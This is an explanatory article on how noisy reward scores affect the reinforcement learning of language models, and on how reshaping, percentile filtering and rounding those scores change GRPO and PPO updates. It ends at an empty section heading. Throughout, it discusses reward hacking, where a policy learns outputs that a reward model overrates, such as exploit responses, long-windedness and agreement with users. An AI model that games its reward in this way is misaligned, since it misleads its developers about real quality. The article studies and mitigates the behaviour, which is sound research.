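# Reward shaping, percentile filtering and discretised rewards in the reinforcement learning of language models

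## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on a noisy reward?

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a large language model. Earlier stages teach the model to predict text and to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scorer gives each one a number called the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

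For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Most requests have no known answer, so developers use either a reward model (a second model, trained on human or machine preferences, that outputs a continuous score) or a judge (a general language model prompted to give a grade, often from 1 to 10). None of these measures quality exactly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even verifiers are inexact, because mathematics checkers usually skip the intermediate steps and a finite set of unit tests cannot cover everything a program might do. Training therefore uses a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want, and engineers loosely call the difference between the two "noise".

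Developers can treat a noisy score before it reaches the optimiser. They can reshape it by passing it through a function or adding terms to it. They can discard some answers or whole prompts according to their scores, often by rank. Or they can round the score to a few levels. Each of these treatments deliberately removes information, some of which may be useful.

### From prompt to update

At each training step, the policy samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to a prompt. The rollouts for one prompt form a group, and the scorer gives each rollout a reward. A raw score of 2.2 means little unless we know how the policy's other attempts scored, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the score to expect on this prompt. The result, often rescaled, is called the advantage. The update makes a rollout's tokens (words and word fragments) more likely if its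 advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger update.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in the course of training a mathematics model, takes its baseline from the group itself. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

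and every token of the rollout receives this same number. The standard deviation here is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with G and not G − 1 in the denominator, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it. They give 8 or 16 rollouts as the conventional group size; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

The update itself comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to stop any one step from going too far. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The optimiser maximises, averaged over tokens,

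$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the clipping parameter ε set to 0.2, the objective stops improving once a token with a positive advantage rises above 1.2 times its old probability, or one with a negative advantage falls below 0.8 times. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with it. Language-model training usually adds a KL penalty, which reduces the objective as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model.

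PPO differs from GRPO in its baseline: it trains a second network, the critic, to predict from each point in a response how much reward is still to come. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it learns by regression on the rewards that training produces, so a badly behaved score can damage the baseline as well as the reward. In symbols, the critic minimises the squared error

$$\big(V(s_t) - R_t\big)^2$$

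where V(s_t) is its prediction after token t and R_t is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from there on. PPO then builds the advantage of each token from the critic's successive surprises:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with γ and λ constants a little below 1.

### What the formula does to eight scores

Suppose a reward model gives eight rollouts the scores 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0. (The numbers are invented.) The rollouts at 2.1 and 2.2 are the good answers. The one at 6.0 is worthless to a reader, but it contains some pattern that the reward model overrates. The mean is 1.84 and the standard deviation 1.69, and GRPO turns the scores into these advantages:

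| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 0.2 | −1.64 | −0.971 |
| Weak answer | 0.9 | −0.94 | −0.556 |
| Weak answer | 1.0 | −0.84 | −0.497 |
| Weak answer | 1.1 | −0.74 | −0.437 |
| Weak answer | 1.2 | −0.64 | −0.378 |
| Good answer | 2.1 | +0.26 | +0.156 |
| Good answer | 2.2 | +0.36 | +0.215 |
| Exploit | 6.0 | +4.16 | +2.469 |

So the exploit gets +2.47 and the best real answer gets +0.215. The exploit receives 87% of the total upward push in this group.

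Another prompt might produce four equally good answers that the reward model happens to score 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. The mean is 7.15 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The top-scoring answer is no better than the others, but it gets six times the push that the best real answer got in the first group, and the lowest-scoring one is pushed down just as hard. Scores of 1, 4, 7 and 10 would have produced the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. With two rollouts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores.

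Right-or-wrong rewards limit the problem. If k of G rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick show, which for a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it multiplies the centred reward by between 2 and 3. The standard deviation of a continuous score has no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines a recommender whose reward was the share of responders who had named an item. When a group contained only one hit, an item named by one of 40 responders earned the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with this reward, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without length control, diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47. A run on a different model with length control trained normally, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case. Scaling by the group's standard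 deviation even helped at the 2-billion-parameter size. The division always weights some prompts more than others, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a question-level difficulty bias.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A scorer makes random errors if it gives the same response different scores on different occasions, as model judges do. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each judged score as the true reward plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the group mean removes only the group's average error. The remaining error has standard deviation σ√(1 − 1/G), which is hardly smaller than σ. The advantage has the wrong sign whenever this error is opposite in sign to the true gap between the rollout's reward and the group mean, and larger than that gap. If the scores in the first group above were the true ones and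 the scorer added errors with σ = 0.5, the answer at 2.2 would get a negative advantage about 22% of the time. The paper computes its summary figure for a response one standard deviation from the mean and describes it as optimistic, since most responses, including both good answers in the example, are closer to the mean.

Sign errors of this kind waste effort, but they have no preferred direction, so they largely cancel over many steps. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write short Python programs. Each time a prompt came up, they inverted all the test results in its group together with probability p. Training without added noise raised the validation reward from 0.487 to 0.890. With p up to 0.20, the result stayed within one percentage point of the clean run. At 0.30 it was within about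 two points, and from 0.40 on it fell substantially. Inverting a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.30, the expected advantage still has the right sign and 40% of its original size.

This does not establish a general tolerance of 30% noise. The 95% confidence interval at p = 0.20 runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. Whole-group inversion is also a mild form of noise. At p = 0.10, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.854 when each test result was flipped separately, though the gap is uncertain because there were few seeds. The experiment excludes, by design, any mistake that the scorer makes every time.

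The evidence suggests that these persistent, systematic errors do harm training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) started from a dataset of mathematics problems with wrong reference answers, which earlier work had used to argue that training tolerates noise. They removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were right or could not be trusted to be wrong. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest gave accuracy 8.5 to 10% below clean training on three sets of benchmarks, no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. When the reference answers were random integers, the model's accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8% below its starting level.

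The random integers show the difference between the two kinds of error. Each was drawn at random only once, so the verifier makes the same mistake every time the prompt returns. Repetition does not average out the error, and a policy can learn the mistake as easily as it could learn the truth. It may learn the mistake more easily if the model already tends to make it. In the main experiment, the wrong reference answers were outputs of the same model that Zhu and Kang went on to train, so the reward reinforced the model's existing errors. Clipping does not help much here because it limits the size of a step without changing its direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that clipping stabilises updates but does not correct the bias from false positives and false negatives.

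Reward models also make systematic errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) links flawed reward models to long-winded answers, overconfidence and agreement with whatever the user believes, among other problems in language models. Its experiments also found a preference for certain positions in a text or a list of options, and a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. The four answers at 7.0 to 7.3 may be another example of systematic error. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such score differences between equally good responses oversensitivity, and argues that a policy can learn them because they depend on the response and not on chance. If the answer at 7.3 scored higher because it used a bulleted list, for example, and lists earn an extra tenth of a point on every prompt, the policy will drift towards lists.

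The 6.0 in the first group is an example of another kind of noise, the rare extreme score. Such scores may do little harm while they stay rare. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy and rewards between −1 and 1, that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly change the result of training, because each output's influence on the gradient scales with its probability. They also find that some errors help, since a low reward for mediocre answers can keep the policy from settling on them. But the larger the error, the less probable the output must be for the guarantee to hold, and the proof doesn't cover a 6.0 among ones and twos because it assumes bounded rewards.

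When the exploit does appear in a step, GRPO limits its advantage but lowers the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. In a group of eight, no rollout can have an advantage above √7, or 2.65. Raising the exploit's score from 6.0 to 60 therefore only increases its advantage from 2.47 to 2.64. But it also raises the group's mean score to 8.59, which gives the best real answer an advantage of −0.33, close to the worst answer's −0.43. The best real answer's advantage becomes negative once the exploit scores more than 8.9. PPO doesn't limit the advantage this way unless its implementers add a limit, and without one the extreme score goes directly into the critic's regression.

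Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, scored ten responses to each of 164 programming problems and found that the reward model was more reliable at high and low scores than at moderate ones. An extreme score is therefore not always suspect. However, an exploit and an excellent answer can both get top scores in a group of responses, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

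### Four failures under one name

Engineers use "collapse" for several different breakdowns that often occur together. The best known is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model stands in for human preferences. When Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, was trained with ordinary PPO, its reward kept climbing while its win rate against the starting model fell. After one pass through the data, the win rate was 0.1% on a benchmark that corrects for length, where the starting model would score 50% against itself. The larger Gemma2-9B showed reward hacking between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps, and then the proxy reward itself collapsed and the win rate dropped to zero. Qwen3-4B-Base,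 trained with the same algorithm, improved gradually and showed no collapse.

A policy's entropy measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In entropy collapse, entropy gets so low that all the rollouts for a prompt come out nearly alike. Their scores then tend to be alike too, and when all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and training on that prompt stops. A noisy reward can contribute to this collapse. In the group of four equally good answers, a policy that keeps getting +1.34 for one answer and −1.34 for another will end up writing only the first. Zhu and Kang saw a milder version in the run on wrong labels, where average reward was 149% higher and entropy fell by 9%. The trained model was up to 6.1% less likely than the untrained one to get at least one correct answer in several attempts, although it did better with a single attempt.

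Responses can become too long or too short. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), nearly all current methods strongly tend to produce responses longer than the question needs. In Fu and colleagues' failed PPO runs, responses were two to four times as long as the starting model's. Training on wrong labels, however, made Zhu and Kang's model write 5.2 to 23.9% less. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that part of the lengthening may come from GRPO's own objective rather than the scorer. The objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of a thousand tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of a hundred tokens gets.

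The last failure, divergence of the critic, can only happen in PPO and its relatives. Drawing on the formulas above, Fu and colleagues hypothesise that very large rewards make the returns vary widely, which makes the critic's squared error hard to minimise. The critic's bad predictions would then distort the advantages and cause the policy to take overly aggressive steps. This agrees with their loss curves and with their finding that limiting the reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. They also cite 2024 work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showing that a KL penalty can fail to contain the damage when the reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows.

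### Where the treatments enter the step

Reshaping changes the reward right after scoring, before any baseline is computed. In the PPO runs of Fu and colleagues, the critic is trained only on the transformed reward. GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the transformed scores, so changing the 6.0 alters the advantages of all eight rollouts.

Rounding also changes the rewards after the reward model has produced them. Viswanathan and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and sort its outputs into clusters that share one reward. With simple rounding to whole numbers, scores from 7.0 to 7.3 all become 7, so the advantage of the four equally good answers is zero, as it should be. But a group of eight wrong answers that a verifier marks 0 also gets zero advantage, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt it cannot yet solve. For that reason, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in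 *ReDit*, do the opposite and add a little random noise to rewards that are too coarse.

Zhang and colleagues sample several responses per prompt from the policy, score them all and use only a subset for the update. In GRPO, it matters whether this filtering happens before or after the advantages are computed. If the filter removes the exploit from the first group beforehand, the mean of the remaining seven scores is 1.24 and the best real answer gets an advantage of +1.48. If it removes the exploit afterwards, the exploit's score of 6.0 still counts towards the mean and standard deviation, and the best real answer's advantage stays at +0.215.

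## What does reshaping a score change in the update?

"Reward shaping" has two meanings. In older work on robots and games, it means adding rewards for intermediate steps, so that an agent that rarely succeeds has something to learn from. In the training of language models, it more often means passing the score of a finished response through a function before computing the advantage. A theorem shows when the older kind leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The newer kind usually has no such guarantee, and most of its users don't want one, because they don't trust the original score to reward the right behaviour.

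### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Carelessly added rewards can lead an agent away from its task. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cycling agent that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still costs only 1, so the agent scores more by riding in circles than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

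The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. A step forward gains potential and a step back loses it again, so circling earns nothing. To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a rollout of T steps:

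$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential occurs twice with opposite signs and cancels. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that the extra rewards have the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates, so a good potential gives the agent a better starting point without changing which policy is optimal.

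For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and all the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping therefore adds the same constant to every rollout's total reward, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. So if GRPO gives each rollout one advantage based on its total reward, any shaping that changes the update cannot be potential-based. A length penalty, for example, changes the totals of long and short responses by different amounts, so it is not potential-based. In PPO, potential-based shaping can change the per-token advantages even though the totals keep their order.

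Training maximises the average score over many responses, and a transform that preserves the order of the scores can still change which policy has the higher average. In the eight invented scores from the previous section, the best real answer scored 2.2, an exploit scored 6.0 and the weakest answer scored 0.2. A policy that always writes the best real answer averages 2.2. A policy that writes the exploit 40% of the time and the weakest answer otherwise averages 2.52. After a sigmoid centred on 1.15 is applied to each score, the averages are 0.74 and 0.56, so the first policy now has the higher average.

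### Shifts and scales

The simplest transform multiplies every score by a positive number a and adds a constant b. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of a group's scores, and let β be the weight of the KL penalty. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it as a separate term, as Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out. Then

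$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

$$\text{PPO:}\quad (a r + b) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = a\Big(r - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big) + b$$

GRPO's normalisation removes any constant added to the scores and any positive factor multiplying them. Converting a judge's grades from a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale therefore has no effect, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt. In PPO, multiplying the scores by 10 makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.

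The shift b matters less in PPO, but it isn't always harmless. Until the critic has learned to expect the extra b, every rollout looks better than predicted, and the update pushes up good and bad responses alike. With γ below 1 there is also a lasting effect, because a bonus at the end of a response is worth more the sooner the response ends, so a positive b favours short answers. Without discounting, the shift leaves the final destination alone. This follows from the known form of the best policy under a KL penalty, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

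$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the reference model and u the reward used in training. Adding b to u multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1, but the effect of multiplying u by a does not cancel.

Outside language models, the agent DreamerV3 (2023) scales returns in this way. It divides them by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles when that gap exceeds 1, so a few extreme returns do not determine the scale. Those returns remain just as extreme relative to the others.

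### Clipping and the sigmoid

A transform changes GRPO's advantages only if it is nonlinear. Its slope at a given score determines how much it shrinks or stretches small gaps between scores near that value.

Clipping replaces every score above an upper limit with that limit, and every score below a lower limit with that lower limit. The slope is 1 between the limits and 0 outside them. The best-known case is the training of agents to play Atari games, where clipping restricts each change in the game score to the range from −1 to 1, so an event worth 1,000 points gives the same reward as one worth 10. The same limits would be useless for the eight scores in the example, because they would turn the six highest, from 1.0 to 6.0, into 1 and give the good answers the same advantage as three of the weak ones. A limit of 3 keeps the good answers distinct and reduces the exploit's advantage from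 +2.47 to +1.83.

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), does this smoothly. It maps any score to a number between 0 and 1 and is steepest at its centre, where its slope is 0.25. Fu and colleagues' Preference as Reward method applies a sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score. Centred on the group's median score of 1.15, the sigmoid turns the exploit's 6.0 into 0.992, the best real answer's 2.2 into 0.741 and the weakest answer's 0.2 into 0.279. Under GRPO, the exploit's advantage then falls from +2.47 to +1.97, and the best real answer's rises from +0.22 to +0.77. The table compares these figures with those for the other transforms in this section. The percentile row ranks scores within the group itself.

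| Transform | Weakest answer (0.2) | Weak answer (1.2) | Best real answer (2.2) | Exploit (6.0) | Exploit's share of the upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.97 | −0.38 | +0.22 | +2.47 | 87% |
| Clip at 3 | −1.50 | −0.31 | +0.88 | +1.83 | 53% |
| Sigmoid centred on 1.15 | −1.43 | −0.32 | +0.77 | +1.97 | 58% |
| Log-sigmoid centred on 1.15 | −1.82 | −0.15 | +0.85 | +1.65 | 50% |
| Percentile | −1.53 | +0.22 | +1.09 | +1.53 | 44% |

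The exploit has the largest advantage in every row, because a transform that preserves order can at most tie 6.0 with 2.2. Clipping at 2.0 creates such a tie, giving the exploit and both good answers +1.15 each, and any lower limit would start to destroy real distinctions. An order-preserving transform of a single score can therefore limit the weight of a wrongly top-ranked response, but demoting that response requires information that the score doesn't contain.

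Bending the scores helps even less with the other problem from the previous section, where four equally good answers score from 7.0 to 7.3. On a sigmoid centred on 1.15, all four fall on the flat upper end, within 0.0007 of each other. Under PPO, that difference would have almost no effect. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now tiny as well, so the advantages are −1.39, −0.40, +0.49 and +1.30, almost the same as without the sigmoid. (Software that adds a small constant to the denominator would shrink them somewhat.) Under GRPO, flattening reduces the influence of a high score only if the same group also contains scores below the flat part of the curve.

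### The log-sigmoid, and several rewards at once

Most transforms are chosen for their shape. Wang and colleagues instead derive theirs from a statement of what training should achieve.

They assume a reward model of the usual Bradley–Terry type, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response z is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,z)). They call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response for the same prompt, with score r_ref. The aim of training is a policy that writes what the reference model would write, given that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) times the probability that y is good. Raising that probability to the power 1/β makes the strength of the preference adjustable. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has exp(u/β) in the same place, so the two agree if u is the logarithm of the probability that the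 response is good:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The slope of this function is close to 1 far below the reference, one half at the reference, and close to 0 far above it. Improving a poor response therefore raises the reward almost as much as it raises the raw score, while improving an excellent one raises the reward very little. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. This seems closer to what a reader would want, and a learned reward model is unlikely to tell two such responses apart reliably.

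The log-sigmoid is bounded above by 0 but has no lower bound, so an extremely low score still produces an extremely low reward. In the table, the log-sigmoid gives the weakest answer the largest negative advantage.

The choice of reference matters a lot. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. Using 0 as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. A Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, and a fixed centre may be far too high for some prompts and far too low for others. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected when every score for a prompt shifts by the same amount.

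In the main experiments, a small PaLM 2 model was trained with PPO. At every distance from the starting model, the policy trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than the one trained on raw scores. It also formatted answers as lists less often and told users to see a doctor or a lawyer less often, two patterns that the raw reward encouraged. The evaluators were a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward model used in training. The larger reward model could detect exploits specific to the smaller one, but perhaps not biases in their shared data.

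The derivation also suggests how to combine several rewards. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so adding the log-sigmoid rewards corresponds to a logical AND. Adding raw scores lets a high score on one property offset a low score on the other. In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, and another does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw sums are equal, but under the log-sigmoid, training raises the odds of the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

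A second reward model can also bring the exploit's combined score below that of the best real answer. Suppose the second model gives the exploit a 10% chance of beating its reference and the real answer a 70% chance. If we add the two models' raw rewards, each measured from its reference, the exploit still leads by 2.65 to 1.90, but if we multiply their probabilities, the real answer leads by 0.52 to 0.10. This works only if the second model doesn't overrate the same pattern.

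### Replacing the score by its percentile

A percentile transform discards the score and keeps only its rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it outscores a random response from the reference model to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and if ties are negligible, the rewards of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly over that range, whatever scale the reward model uses. Applying a sigmoid or any other strictly increasing function to the scores first does not change the calibrated reward, because it preserves their order.

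The slope of this transform is the density of reference scores, so it widens gaps where scores are crowded and narrows them where scores are sparse. In the example, the step from 2.2 to 6.0 counts as much as the step from 1.1 to 1.2. This gives the exploit its smallest share of the upward push in the table, but it also gives a weak answer a positive advantage just for being in the upper half. The four equally good answers keep the same advantages because their scores were already evenly spaced. The transform also removes the information that an answer is far better than the next best when that is really the case.

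Developers must estimate the percentile from samples. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference responses per prompt. With that many, their error bound guarantees with 95% probability that all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true values. With 8 samples the bound is 0.48, which is too loose to be much use, although typical errors would be smaller.

Matrenok and colleagues use percentiles for a further reason. They want to train on a fixed set of scored responses, without sampling new rollouts at every step, by fitting the formula for the best policy directly. This requires the formula's normalising constant, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Rare high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, the paper estimates that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Percentiles are uniformly distributed, so the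 constant becomes an easy integral:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

Training then adjusts the policy until β log(π/π₀) for each response equals its percentile minus β log Z. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score was the share of tests passed, the method raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, reached 30.2%. On general chat, the method beat the alternatives with Llama and roughly matched the best of them with Mistral 7B.

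These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the percentile, because the rival methods differ in other ways. Matrenok and colleagues also found less bias towards long answers than with DPO, but a method that used raw score differences showed the same improvement, so the percentile probably wasn't responsible. For one of the two chat datasets, a single reference response per prompt was enough. With a single reference, the estimated percentile can only be 0 or 1, so one bit seems to have captured the useful part of the continuous reward on that dataset.

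Balashankar and colleagues apply a further function to the percentile, chosen according to how people will use the finished model. If users will sample several responses and keep the best, the top of the distribution matters most in training, so they use an exponential such as e^(10u), where u is the percentile, to widen the differences between high percentiles. This raised win rates in best-of-four comparisons by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the strongest alternative. To protect against attackers who keep the worst of several responses, they widen the differences between low percentiles instead. Percentiles can also be used in the baseline, as a rank that a rollout has to exceed, without changing the rewards.

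### Rare scores and the KL penalty

Developers who leave their scores unbounded often rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy away from absurd responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Formally, a tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

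$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all }t>0$$

If the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target M and any ε above 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. The proof constructs one. Choose a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. The average score rises by roughly c or more, however large t is. The KL cost is at most about

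$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

and under a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme response 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms). With t = 1,000,000, only one in 100,000 responses is extreme, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats for at least the same gain. If the tail were exponential, e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t was.

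If errors in the reward model cause the heavy tail, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while true quality stays at the level of the reference model. The theorems also show that when the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in average score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the errors are not independent of true quality, and they use this to explain why reward hacking occurs even with light-tailed reward models.

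The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The paper's measurements are also reassuring, since the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for adversarial inputs found none that scored high enough to make up for its low probability. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and future reward models may behave differently.

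A bounded reward removes this failure. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a policy with KL divergence d from the reference model can raise the average of a reward between 0 and 1 by at most √(d/2). For the 0.0003 nats above, that is about 0.012. The bound has to apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues show that squashing the average instead can make things worse, because the policy then gains almost nothing from more reward and can reduce its KL divergence by limiting itself to rare, extreme responses. Bounds also do harm when the extremes are real. In their example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

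When exploits are more common, bounding the score reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of an exploit that scores 6.0, relative to the best real answer, by e³⁸ when trained on raw scores and by 12 when the scores first pass through a sigmoid.

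## Does bounding a reward model's score prevent reward hacking?

Bounding the score prevents some failures and delays others. The most detailed evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who compared their bounded reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), with seven other treatments and then tested it on four base models and with several algorithms. In their runs, PAR prevented win rate and proxy reward from collapsing together, which happened only with algorithms that train a critic. PAR was less effective against slow reward hacking, and it didn't raise the best quality that a policy reached during training.

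### Preference as Reward

For each prompt, PAR samples M responses from the reference model (the policy as it was before reinforcement learning) and scores them with the same reward model as the rollouts. A rollout with score r then receives the reward

$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that people would prefer the rollout to that reference response. PAR's reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of how often the rollout would beat the reference responses. With a single reference, a rollout that scores 1.4 points above it gets 0.80, and one that scores 3 points above it gets 0.95. Raising the score further can add less than 0.05 to the reward.

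Fu and colleagues used ten references per prompt by default, but using only one gave almost the same training curves. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without a reference, worked much worse.

PAR's design is based on two principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, its score minus the reference score, z, starts near zero, where PAR's sigmoid is steepest. A test of the second principle used the function σ(3(z − 3)), which has the same bounds as PAR but is almost flat at the start. The policy improved more slowly, and reward hacking still set in later in training, so a bound alone is not enough. At z = 3 this function has a slope of 0.75, compared with 0.045 for PAR, so the policy gains about 17 times as much from a small increase in an already high score. Several other curves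 with roughly PAR's shape, including steeper sigmoids, did about as well.

The paper also offers a theorem about the critic. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the return G_t that the critic has to predict satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t]\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size, and a variable confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This bound is very loose. It is one million when γ = 0.999 and infinite without discounting. The proof also assumes that the KL penalty is small enough to keep each token's reward between −1 and 1.

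The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so PAR's contribution to the return lies between 0 and 1 and has a variance of at most 0.25. The same is true of any reward between 0 and 1, including the curve that failed. Bounding may therefore make returns easier for the critic to predict, but this is no reason to prefer the sigmoid, and it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In one version of the paper, Fu and colleagues also state that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. That can't be true as stated, because the sigmoid multiplied by one half is also such a function and gives a quarter of the variance.

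### Eight treatments of one reward

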